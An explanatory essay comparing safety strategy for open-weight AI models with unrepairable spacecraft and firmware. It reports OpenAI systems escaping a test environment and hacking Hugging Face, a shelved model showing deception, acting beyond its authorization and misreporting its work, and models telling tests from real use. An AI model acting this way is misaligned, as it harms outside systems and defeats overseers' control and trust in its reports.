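# Safety strategy for AI models that cannot be recalled or updated after release

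## Why can a released AI model not be recalled or updated?

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is, after training, a very large file of numbers. Some developers keep that file on their own computers and let people use the model through a website or an app. Others publish the file, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it. A developer cannot take back a published model. If it turns out to have a serious flaw, or to give real help to someone planning an attack, the copies people have already downloaded will keep working as before.

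A published AI model is harder to correct than most products. A carmaker can recall a faulty batch, and a phone maker can send out a software fix overnight. A published model is more like a spacecraft that no mechanic will visit, or a device built with no way to receive new software. Engineers have built such things for decades and have developed methods for doing so. Whether those methods carry over to AI depends on what a developer gives up by publishing a model, which depends on what a model is.

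### Weights and open-weight release

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. It does this through billions of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. The developer starts with random weights, then repeatedly measures how badly the model predicts real text and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. If θ stands for all the weights and L(θ) for the error on a batch of examples, one step of basic training replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small step size. After training, θ contains everything the model has learned, including its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain requests.

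Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts. The procedure adjusts the model's weights in the same way whatever the purpose, so training on examples of compliance can reverse the changes made by training on examples of refusal. Anyone who has the weights can therefore change how the model behaves, and some users remove its safeguards, the measures the developer added to stop it from giving dangerous help. People often publish their modified copies, which are called derivatives.

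*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. The press tends to call such models "open source", but most come without the training data or code that produced them. The difference hardly matters for recall, because the weights are enough to run and fine-tune the model. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that has a stake in openness because it publishes open models itself.

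Once a model's weights are published, anyone can legally and easily copy them. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive. However, Tse and colleagues point out that running or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they conclude that the risk of deliberate misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

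The alternative is hosted access. The provider keeps the weights, customers send their requests to the provider's computers, and only the answers travel back.

### Withdrawal, repair and observation

After publishing a model, a developer can no longer withdraw it, repair every copy, or see what people do with it.

A developer cannot withdraw a released model because its weights are a file that can run without contacting the developer's computers. The programs that run the file are separate pieces of software, many of them free, so if a developer built an expiry date into one, a user could load the same weights into another. Deleting the original download page stops downloads only from that page. The developer can also ask hosting sites to take down their copies. If Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, cooperated, the model would be much harder to find, but copies would remain on private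 disks, company servers, and sites whose owners ignore the request. Derivatives are even harder to track down, since they may have other names and no longer match the original file. A legal order to withdraw a model faces the same difficulty.

The developer can still correct a fault and publish a better version, but nobody has to adopt it. Tse and colleagues contrast this with a hosted model, where the provider can give every user the fix at once. A company that has fine-tuned the old version may keep it because switching would mean repeating that work and testing the result again. Someone who wants the dangerous behaviour also has good reason to keep the old version. A voluntary update therefore reaches conscientious users first and may never reach the users the developer was worried about.

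Derivatives make flaws in a released model harder to repair. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to everything built on it, and those applications may fail together. Correcting the original model doesn't fix its derivatives. The maker of each derivative has to learn of the flaw, determine whether it survived fine-tuning, and act.

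The developer of an open-weight model also loses the ability to observe how it is used. This loss is less visible than the other two, but it weakens whatever control the developer has left. A hosted provider receives every request and can look for patterns, such as one customer asking a long series of questions about breaking into a particular kind of industrial system, and can then close the account. It can also attach a hidden mark to the text or images the model produces, so that others can recognise them as machine-made. With an open-weight model, the requests never reach the developer, and users can run the model without any marking. The developer cannot detect abuse or trace it to a source, and so may not learn that there is anything to repair. This is a difference of degree, since Tse and colleagues concede that even hosted providers have only a narrow view of what their customers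 do with the answers.

### What a provider can do with a hosted model

OpenAI used these powers in its autumn 2026 releases. On September 3 it launched GPT-6 Astra as a hosted model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own risk framework, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before the launch, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and had set up monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised. It also planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers at first.

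Of these protections, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The monitoring and restricted access depend on the model running on computers that OpenAI controls, so neither would apply to a downloaded copy.

An incident two months earlier suggests how much can depend on such protections. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI systems escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the incident. This is the company's assessment of its own safeguards, and it does not separate those inside the model from those around it. But to the extent that the protection came from outside the model, the same weights were dangerous without it and tolerable with it, and publishing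 them would have let whoever downloaded them choose whether to use it.

Hosting also lets a provider change a model after launch. OpenAI launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the second half of September and updated both in October. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October 7 safety report on the update, has sections on resistance to manipulation, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. When a provider replaces a hosted model in this way, customers do not have to install anything, because their next request goes to the new version. The provider can also switch a model off, although it cannot take back the answers people have already received.

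In a more famous case from the same weeks, OpenAI cancelled a model before releasing it, so there was nothing to recall. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Several news outlets reported at the end of September that OpenAI had cancelled or scrapped its newest model. These reports are easy to mistake for news of a recall because a model with a similar name, GPT-6 Astra, had gone on sale earlier that month, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The cancellation applied only to its planned successor.

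Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision. The new model had shown what the company regarded as high levels of deception, and it tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back. In a statement that Sunil quotes, Jain said the model improved on its predecessor in some areas but fell short on "scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to the user. OpenAI went on to launch a later version, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

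OpenAI made this decision before release, so a developer that plans to publish weights could do the same. After release, their options differ. Suppose OpenAI had missed the deception in its tests and customers had discovered it in November. OpenAI could have switched the model off that day or moved everyone back to the older one. A developer that had published the weights in October could only have issued a warning, released a better version and written to the hosting sites.

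### A choice that works in one direction

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterward. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. A developer that holds back a harmless model loses the benefits of openness only until it publishes, whereas one that publishes a dangerous model cannot reverse the mistake. Publishing immediately gives up all of what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open while information is still coming in.

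That is a reason for care, but far from a reason never to publish. Waiting has drawbacks too, and if comparable weights are already in circulation, the marginal risk, meaning the danger that one more release adds, may be small. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of an open-weight model. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that Aidan Clark, who led the project, thought highly of the model's capabilities but wrote that "our bar for an open source model is high" and that the team needed more time. OpenAI published the weights that August as gpt-oss.

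The problem eases only partly as newer models overtake a published one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try such techniques on an old model, including some invented after its developer judged it safe to publish. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release.

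The difference between hosted and open-weight models also affects who should decide what is safe. Sunil reports that after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Kate Devlin, a professor of artificial intelligence and society at King's College London, remarked that technology companies, not regulators, still make that decision. A regulator that disagrees can at least demand changes to a hosted model after launch, whereas the company's judgement on the day it publishes an open-weight model is very nearly final.

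A closed model can also become an open one against its developer's will. If an intruder steals the weights, or an employee or research partner leaks them, the copies work as well as published ones would, and the developer cannot recall or update them. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been sharing with approved researchers, on a public file-sharing network. A thief who keeps the weights private leaves the developer worse off in one respect than a public leak would, because outside researchers who might have found and reported flaws never see them. A provider that relies on hosting a model to keep it safe therefore also relies on keeping the weights secure.

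### Why developers publish weights anyway

Many of the properties that make open-weight models hard to control also make them useful. A hospital can run one on its own machines, which keeps patients' records in the building but also prevents the developer from seeing what the hospital asks. Because no one can withdraw a user's copy, the user does not have to worry that a provider will alter the model, raise its price or shut it down.

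Tse and colleagues describe the other benefits. Outside researchers can audit an open-weight model for bugs and biases and compare its behaviour with its developer's claims. They can also attack it with the same tools a real adversary would use, which is a more realistic test than sending questions to a hosted model. Some research on how models arrive at their answers requires direct access to the weights, although the weights alone are not enough to repeat the original training. Security teams can adapt a model and run it on their own systems while responding to an intrusion. Communities whose languages commercial providers neglect can fine-tune a model themselves, and people without a reliable internet connection can use one offline. Open weights also let smaller firms and poorer countries build on advanced AI without depending on a few companies, which helps keep power from concentrating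 in those companies.

These advantages have made open-weight models a large part of the industry. Tse and colleagues write that open weights "are becoming the foundation of global AI" and that releases near the frontier are accelerating. Nobody knows exactly how many people use open-weight models. A hosting site can count downloads, but the developer can't tell whether a downloaded copy is sitting unused or serving a million customers.

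## How do engineers prepare a spacecraft they may never be able to repair?

People rarely service a spacecraft in person after launch. Astronauts could visit the Hubble Space Telescope five times to replace parts because it orbits within reach of a crewed spacecraft, but repair crews cannot reach most satellites and probes. Their operators can only send commands by radio and read the measurements that come back. Engineers still plan for losing this control, even though it is more than the publisher of an open-weight model keeps after release.

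Engineers build parts stronger than the mission should need, include spares, test the craft as it will fly, and program it to put itself in a stable state when something breaks. They also work hard to keep the radio link and the ability to load new software, because they use both to fix problems that testing missed.

### Factors of safety and margins

Structural engineers start with the limit load, the largest load a part should meet in service. They multiply it by a factor of safety and check that the part can bear the result. For metal structures, NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) requires a factor of at least 1.4 against breaking. Engineers also use "factor of safety" for the ratio a part actually achieves, which is its capacity divided by its expected load.

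How much a part has left over after meeting the requirement is its margin of safety:

margin = capacity / (required factor × limit load) − 1

Suppose a bracket has a limit load, or expected load, of 100 units of force and breaks at 210. With NASA's safety factor of 1.4, it must bear at least 140 units, so its margin is 210/(1.4 × 100) − 1 = 0.5. This means the bracket can bear 50% more than the required 140 units. A part with a margin of zero just passes, and one with a negative margin must be redesigned.

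The safety factor rises where engineers know less. NASA asks for 2.0 in safety-critical composite structures at joints and changes of thickness, where stresses are hard to calculate. Glass gets 3.0 because it always contains flaws, and cracks can grow in it. The factor is 5.0 if engineers rely on calculation without a strength test. The European standards body ECSS (2019) accounts for some of this uncertainty explicitly, with one multiplier for how well the mathematical model represents the structure and another for how mature the design is.

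NASA bases the factor of 1.4 on experience rather than on a target probability of failure, and a project that wants to use probabilities instead needs case-by-case approval. The factor applies only when engineers know the service environment and limit loads well and the materials have well-measured properties. If an unforeseen event raises the load to 250, the bracket in the example will break despite its calculated margin.

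Engineers treat weight, electric power and computer capacity similarly. Designs tend to grow as they mature, so a project starts with a large reserve and reduces it as the estimates become more certain. Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), the rulebook of a NASA centre that builds science satellites, calls for more than 25 percent spare power in the earliest studies and 5 percent at launch. Goddard also holds some reserve for the whole mission to cover "unknown unknowns", which uses fewer resources than letting every team pad its own estimate.

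The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that runs many of the agency's planetary probes, starts with a far larger reserve of computing capacity. The planned software may use no more than a quarter of a processor's capacity when engineers choose it, and up to 80 percent by launch. NASA's software engineering handbook attributes the large initial reserve to JPL's experience with unprecedented missions, whose software often has to do much more by the end of development than anyone planned at the start.

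These percentages are easy to misread beside the structural ones because the formulas differ, so anyone who borrows a margin from another field has to use that field's formula too. A computing margin is the unused share of capacity, so a computer with a 50 percent margin could do twice its estimated work, while the bracket with a structural margin of 0.5 can carry one and a half times its required load. Goddard calculates mass margins in a third way, dividing by the current estimate of the craft's mass.

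### Spares that fail together

A spare part helps only if it still works when the original has failed. If two computers each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a mission, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that disables both at once, the risk of losing both rises to about 1.1 in 1,000, about eleven times the original figure, and a third identical computer would barely reduce it.

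Goddard Space Flight Center asks projects with redundant systems to look for any single fault that could make both the original and the backup unusable. For example, two supposedly separate wires may run through the same poorly supported connector, or a fault may block the switch that would activate the backup. Full redundancy is expensive, and many missions fly without it. Goddard accepts that leaving in a single point of failure can be sensible, provided engineers understand the risk and tell senior management about it.

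The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, launched in 2005, had several identical copies of its file system. After launch, engineers discovered that one solar flare could corrupt all the copies during aerobraking, when the craft repeatedly dipped into the Martian atmosphere to lower its orbit. NASA concluded that the mission could have failed if the computer had needed those files to restart at that point. More copies stored in the same way would have been exposed to the same flare.

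### Testing in the state in which it will fly

Goddard's rule for testing is "test as you fly". Engineers should run the real hardware with the real software, in conditions as close to the mission's as possible, because a substitute part or an artificial setup can hide a fault. The final tests should cover the whole system, from an instrument's sensor through the spacecraft to the ground system that receives the data.

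Steering systems show why testing the pieces separately is not enough. A spacecraft measures its own rotation and fires a thruster to counteract it. If someone has reversed a sign between the sensor and the thruster, each component can still pass its own test, but in orbit the thruster will speed up the rotation. Goddard wants engineers to check the direction of the response from end to end, preferably with an independent observer. It also recommends including a way to reverse the sign by command after launch.

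To test the strength of a metal structure, engineers can build a second copy and load it to 1.4 times the limit load, which is NASA's standard practice for rockets and for craft that carry people. For other spacecraft, they may instead load the structure that will fly, but only to 1.2 times the limit load, and design it so that this load will not bend it permanently. This saves the cost of a copy, but NASA acknowledges that no test then directly verifies the load at which the structure would bend or break.

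Nobody can fully reproduce space on Earth. Goddard expects every project to have some tests that differ from flight conditions, and it has engineers from several divisions review together each difference and the risk it leaves. Passing a series of tests also puts only a loose limit on the chance of a rare failure.

Engineers need to take particular care with hardware that worked well on earlier missions, because it may not work as well at a different temperature or radiation level, or when used differently. If any of these conditions change, Goddard asks engineers to qualify the part again for its new use.

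### What happens when a fault occurs out of contact

Radiation in space can flip a bit in a computer's memory and so alter an instruction. *Flight Software in the Space Department* (Malcom and Utterback, 1999) describes how engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory deal with this. Error-correcting circuits can repair one flipped bit in a memory location but can only detect two. The software therefore uses a process called scrubbing, in which it repeatedly reads through the whole memory and rewrites any location with a single error before a second one can occur there.

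Other faults leave the software stuck, for instance in an endless loop. A watchdog timer handles these by counting down to zero and then restarting the computer. Working software regularly resets the timer before it reaches zero. If the software freezes, the resets stop, and the computer restarts without anyone on Earth having to notice the problem.

Restarting a spacecraft's computer does not fix the problem if it loads the same corrupted data again. NASA advises designing the computer to record each failed attempt and rely on less stored data each time, down to a minimal startup that uses only the equipment needed to keep the spacecraft operating and in contact. Some missions have carried a separate version of their software for this purpose, which could run without a file system.

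A spacecraft enters safe mode when it detects a fault that threatens its survival. It holds a stable orientation, generates at least as much power as it uses, keeps its temperature within limits, and sends a signal to Earth at predictable times while it waits for commands. At JPL, engineers typically design safe mode to last 14 days without help, based on the interval between radio contacts. Goddard adds that the fault that triggered safe mode must not be able to disable it too, and that safe mode should use as little hardware as possible, because any component it relies on may already have failed.

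Waiting for instructions from Earth is sometimes the worst response. If a probe shuts down halfway through the engine burn meant to put it into orbit, it will fly past the planet. During such manoeuvres, NASA wants the onboard software to restore whatever the craft needs and finish the job, because instructions might arrive too late. The designers have to decide before launch when the craft should stop and when it should carry on.

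Safe mode can also fail. In 1997 NASA lost Lewis, an Earth-observing satellite, soon after launch. Investigators traced the loss directly to a technically flawed safe mode. According to their findings, which NASA includes in its software guidance, the operators had relied on the unproven mode and had not monitored the spacecraft closely enough in its first days. Better monitoring might have prevented the loss despite the flaw.

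### Keeping repair possible

Because all these measures may not be enough, space engineers try hard to avoid building something they cannot change. NASA's *Links to Software Design Principles* includes "the capability for commanding modification of the software, and for preventing unwanted modifications" among its design rules. NASA's fuller guidance explains that operators may need to correct a fault, work around failing hardware, improve performance, or adapt to conditions that differ from the forecast. In 2004, for example, as the two Mars Exploration Rovers approached Mars, controllers changed the timing of their parachutes in response to new data on the density of the planet's atmosphere.

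Engineers have even found ways to change how programs behave when they are stored in memory that can't be rewritten. One instrument on the Jupiter probe Galileo had its program in four kilobytes of memory that was permanently fixed at manufacture. Its programmers made the code jump, at chosen points, to an address in rewritable memory, where a single instruction normally sent the processor straight back. They could add new behaviour by loading a longer set of instructions at that address. Malcom and Utterback report that these "patch hooks" let the team save the instrument's main scientific objectives after Galileo's main antenna failed to open fully, which reduced the rate at which the probe could send data.

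Every update can also break a spacecraft that was working. NASA advises changing one memory at a time and leaving the backup alone until the new version has been shown to work. Before using an upload, operators should compare its checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, with the expected value. The two will almost always differ if any data was lost or altered during transmission. The rest of the time, the memory should be locked against writing so that a stray command or hardware fault can't change the program.

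*On-board software maintenance operations analysis for modern LEO satellites* (Casanova-Álvarez, Rojo and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators updated the software on EarthCARE, a European and Japanese satellite that has studied clouds since May 2024. The satellite has two processors, one kept switched off as a spare. Each has a memory divided into two banks that can hold duplicate copies of the software. While operators rewrite one bank, they can set the computer to use the other if it has to restart.

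EarthCARE's operators made three updates in the satellite's first year. One changed only 20 bytes, and they made it live during a single radio contact. A much larger update in April 2025 had to fit around contacts of eight minutes or less. The team sent the new code up in batches, confirmed that each batch had arrived complete, and only then unlocked the memory. If a transfer had failed, the memory would have stayed locked and the satellite would have rejected the commands without harm. The team also tried to write to the memory away from high-radiation regions, because unlocked memory is more vulnerable to corruption.

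Engineers repaired Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977, from 24 billion kilometres away. The probe had stopped sending readable data on November 14, 2023, but was still receiving commands. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) describes how the team traced the problem to a single failed memory chip, which had held part of the software for packaging data. They could not fix the chip, and no free block of memory was large enough for the missing code, so they split the code across several locations and corrected every reference to the old addresses. They sent the first part on April 18, 2024. A signal takes about 22 and a half hours each way, so they did not see that the repair had worked until April 20. Scientific American reported that all the remaining instruments later resumed sending data.

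Even after diagnosing the fault, the engineers could not have done anything about it without a working receiver and rewritable memory with some unused space.

### Viking 1 and Mars Observer

An update that operators hoped would prolong Viking 1's life ended the mission instead. The lander had been on Mars since 1976, and by 1982 its batteries were fading. One of its two radio receivers had failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna, so both sending and receiving depended on the stored settings that kept this antenna pointed at Earth. According to Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, battery experts recommended a new charging routine and controllers sent it on November 19, 1982, but the lander did not respond.

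The team first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. They soon realised that the new routine had overwritten the antenna's pointing data, so the antenna was now turning according to numbers meant for a battery charger. Accounts of the loss often say instead that the update overwrote software.

The engineers fed those numbers into an old simulation of the lander to work out where the antenna might be pointing. They calculated that a powerful transmitter could still get commands through, even from well outside the antenna's main beam. For months they tried to reset the computer, revive the batteries and turn the antenna back. NASA had retired the computers that once sent Viking's commands automatically, so staff were entering them by hand, at about two minutes a command. The recovery needed at least 30 commands every 20 minutes, so programmers had to write new software first. The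 engineers never regained contact, and without a signal from the lander, nobody could confirm the diagnosis.

As a fallback, controllers had loaded a program in January 1982 that would make the lander transmit by itself after about two months without contact. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that engineers would listen for the first such transmission on May 5, 1983, but they heard nothing. The program guarded against the loss of the last receiver, but it still needed the antenna to point at Earth, so the mistake that had cut off commands could also make the fallback fail.

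NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993 and never established why. On August 21, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, the probe began to pressurise its fuel tanks. Its transmitter was off to protect the tubes inside from shock, according to JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*. It should have come back on a few minutes later, but controllers never received another signal. Time's *Lost in Space* reported that the probe was also programmed to contact Earth if it heard nothing for five days, but no signal came then either.

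The investigators had no measurements from the critical minutes, so they worked through about 60 possible failures, according to NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993). They thought it most likely that oxidiser had leaked past valves during the eleven-month flight and mixed with fuel in the tubing, causing a massive failure of the propulsion system. Laboratory tests supported this explanation but could not prove it. Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* (1995) adds a plausible reason for the silence. If the probe had begun to spin fast, it would have entered an emergency mode that interrupted its stored commands, including the one to switch the transmitter back on.

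The board also criticised NASA for trusting too much in hardware, software and procedures inherited from satellites with quite different missions. It found, for example, that the valves separating fuel from oxidiser were unsuitable for an interplanetary flight, though it could not directly link the programme's wider weaknesses to the loss. It also recommended that operators be able to see, through telemetry, what a spacecraft is doing during critical events. Goddard now asks for live contact at such moments wherever possible, and otherwise for the craft to record enough data for engineers to reconstruct what happened.

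### Rules that protect other people

Most of the practices described so far protect the mission, and its managers can choose to accept more risk. NASA will approve a lower structural factor if a project can justify it, and Goddard reviews cheap, experimental missions less formally than expensive ones. One category of these missions is called "Do No Harm", which means roughly that the mission may fail but must not endanger anyone else.

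Regulators set numerical limits on the danger a rocket launch may pose to the public. Analysts take each way the rocket could fail, multiply its probability by the number of people it would be expected to kill or seriously injure, and add up the results. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 licensing rule, the total for the general public may not exceed 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, or one per 10,000 launches. No individual member of the public may face a risk above one in a million. These limits apply regardless of the cargo's value. Where a failure could have severe consequences, the operator generally also needs a way to end the flight, such as shutting down the engines or destroying the rocket before it can reach a populated area.

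NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) set a similar limit for satellites that fall back to Earth, allowing a risk of no more than 1 in 10,000 that the surviving debris will injure or kill someone. Suppose the fragments could together hit anyone within 8 square metres, and the land and sea below the orbit average 12.5 people per square kilometre, or 0.0000125 per square metre. The expected number of casualties is then 8 × 0.0000125 = 0.0001, which equals the limit. If a design exceeds the limit, engineers can use materials that burn up more completely, or keep enough fuel to steer the satellite into an empty stretch of ocean.

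Planetary protection extends the same concern to other worlds, where microbes from Earth could spread or ruin the search for native life. Space agencies generally follow limits set by COSPAR, an international scientific committee. A Mars lander that is not looking for life may carry no more than 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces, with an average of at most 300 per square metre. A Mars orbiter is exempt from a limit on microbes if its operator shows that it has at most a 1 percent chance of hitting the planet within 20 years of launch and at most a 5 percent chance within 50. A mission to Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice, must keep the chance of contaminating that ocean below 1 in 10,000.

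These limits cover years in which a craft may no longer respond, so operators sometimes have to destroy it while they can still control it. By 2017 the Saturn probe Cassini was running out of fuel, and without fuel NASA could not have kept it from one day hitting Enceladus, a moon that might support life. Controllers steered it into Saturn's atmosphere, where it burned up.

Leftover fuel, pressurised gas or a charged battery can make a dead satellite or rocket stage explode years later and scatter fragments across Earth orbits that other spacecraft use. The US government's 2019 debris guidelines limit the chance of an accidental explosion during the mission to less than 1 in 1,000. After the mission, operators should burn or vent the fuel, release the pressure and discharge the batteries, a process called passivation. The guidelines set no single figure for how much energy may remain, but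 it must be too little to break the craft apart. They allow a satellite to stay in low orbit for up to 25 years after its mission. The US Federal Communications Commission adopted a five-year limit in 2022 for satellites it licenses, and ESA did the same for its own missions in 2023.

Passivation usually makes repair impossible, since a satellite without power cannot receive commands. NASA accepted that loss with the Viking 1 orbiter, the lander's companion craft, in 1980. Mudgway records that controllers ran its engine until the fuel was gone and, on August 7, shut down its radio transmitters while they still had control. International agreements required the shutdown because a transmitter that nobody can switch off may interfere with other users of the same frequency for years.

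The same concern applied to the lander's new automatic fallback program. NASA required that operators be able to turn a spacecraft's transmitters on and off from the ground, but this program would keep transmitting after the last receiver had failed, so the engineers had to ask for an exemption. They pointed out that a timer in the program would shut the transmitter down permanently in 1996, and that even if the timer failed, the lander's decaying power source would by then be too weak to run the transmitter. NASA granted the exemption on January 20, 1982, a week before controllers sent the program to Mars.

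## What happens when a device already sold has a flaw that no update can reach?

A spacecraft team looks after one machine and usually knows its condition. A company that sells phones, game consoles or pacemakers may have millions of devices in use by customers. Some owners never connect their devices to the internet, some ignore update notices, and a few prefer the flawed version.

Some of the code in these devices is also permanent. Almost all electronic devices contain firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. According to the US standards agency NIST, manufacturers often install firmware in a form they cannot change, and may rarely or never update it during a device's life.

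### Why some code is permanent

Each time a phone starts, it checks that nobody has tampered with its software. The maker calculates a digital signature from the software file and a secret key, and the phone tests that signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes the file, the test fails, and an attacker cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version without the secret key.

Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that an iPhone makes these checks in sequence. Start-up code called the Boot ROM checks the next program, which checks the core of the operating system before running it. Nothing checks the Boot ROM, so Apple writes it into the chip during manufacture, along with the public key. Engineers call such code a root of trust because every later check depends on it. An attacker who could rewrite it could make the phone accept any software. Read-only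 memory prevents this, but it also prevents Apple from correcting mistakes in the code.

There is also a practical reason to leave start-up code alone. If the power fails while a device is rewriting this code, the device may be unable to start and try again. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), a guide from the organisation that develops internet standards, therefore assumes that at least a minimal part of the code will not change.

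### Making the rest replaceable

Designers can limit the problem by keeping the permanent part small. In Moran's design, a device checks that an update has a valid signature, is meant for that kind of device, and is newer than the installed version. Without the last check, an attacker could reinstall an old version with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. Updates should normally install without the owner's help, since many of these devices have no screen. A power cut during installation must not disable the device.

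Many phones guard against a bad update by keeping two slots for system software, much like the two memory banks on the EarthCARE satellite. Unlike the satellite, phones switch slots without an operator. According to the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*, the phone checks the new version and restarts from it. If several attempts to start fail, the phone goes back to the old slot.

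This protects the owner only from faults that show up early. Once the new version has started and passed its checks, the phone marks it as good. If a fault appears a week later, the maker has to send another update.

### Permanent flaws in phones and consoles

In September 2019 a researcher published a way to exploit a flaw in the Boot ROM of many Apple devices. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, a US security organisation, found that it affected iPhones from the 4S to the X, launched between 2011 and 2017, and some iPads, watches and other products. An attacker with the device in hand could run their own code on it. Because the Boot ROM is read-only, no software update could correct the flaw, and replacing the device was the only sure fix.

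Apple's newest phones at the time, the XS, XR and 11, had corrected chips, but Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) pointed out that Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which had the flaw. Correcting it would have required new masks, the templates for printing circuits onto chips, and the security firm thought Apple was unlikely to make them. Phones with the flaw stayed in use for years, and Apple supported the iPhone 8 and X through its 2022 system release.

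Other parts of the design limited the damage. Hatleback and colleagues noted that restarting the phone removed the attacker's changes, and that a separate security processor still protected some data from anyone without the owner's passcode or fingerprint. Because that processor did not depend entirely on the start-up code, the permanent flaw in that code did not expose everything on the phone.

The corrected phones had a different permanent flaw, which the research firm Paradigm Shift disclosed in June 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*. It affects chips from 2018 and 2019, including those in the iPhone XS, XR and 11. Apple replied that its later chips did not have the flaw and that an attacker could not use it to read users' files directly. The researchers agreed that it did not break the security processor, but warned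 that it opened more ways to attack it. Anyone who replaced an older iPhone with one of these models in 2019 therefore got rid of the known flaw but acquired another that became public seven years later.

Nintendo had a similar problem with its Switch console. In April 2018, researchers made public a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the console's main chip, which came from Nvidia. Other products with the same chip included Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's own Shield media player, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018). The researchers had reportedly warned manufacturers about three months earlier, but a warning could not help with consoles already sold. Gadgets 360's *Nintendo Switch Hacked and Nintendo May Not Be Able to Patch It* put that number at 14 million or more.

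Nintendo corrected the code in new Switch consoles at the factory, but it had no way to load the correction onto consoles it had already made. PC Perspective's *thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy nintendo switch* (2018) reported that new consoles had the correction by July 2018.

The person exploiting the Switch's flaw was often its owner, who might want to run unapproved software or cheat at games. Such an owner would have had little reason to install a fix even if Nintendo could have supplied one. Nintendo still controlled its online service, and the security company Virsec (2018) noted that players caught cheating could be banned from online games, but a ban would not affect someone who plays offline. Nintendo did not launch a successor until June 2025, so the early consoles were still part of its current generation seven years after the disclosure.

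### Devices inside patients

Some devices can take an update only in a clinic. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new firmware for Abbott pacemakers because an attacker could have used commercially available equipment to change their settings. Mulero (2018), in *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*, calls this the FDA's first recall over cybersecurity. The "recall" meant updating the pacemakers while they stayed implanted, and the FDA and Abbott advised against removing them as a precaution.

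Abbott's pacemaker firmware update took about three minutes, but each of the 465,000 affected devices in the United States had to be updated at an appointment, the American Hospital Association (2017) told its members. ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* put the worldwide total at about three-quarters of a million. Abbott installed the new firmware at the factory on pacemakers made from August 28, 2017, Fornell (2017) reported.

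NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors, warned that a pacemaker might not pace the heart for one to three minutes while the update downloaded, and that a very few devices might malfunction permanently. Doctors had to weigh those risks against the risk of an attack, though no attack was known to have harmed a patient. Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* reported that most doctors had little experience judging cybersecurity risks.

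Abbott declined to tell Fox Business how many patients had received the update. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received it at their next clinic visit and the rest left with the old firmware. None of the updated pacemakers failed to pace, which is reassuring about common risks, but a study can easily miss a malfunction that affects very few devices.

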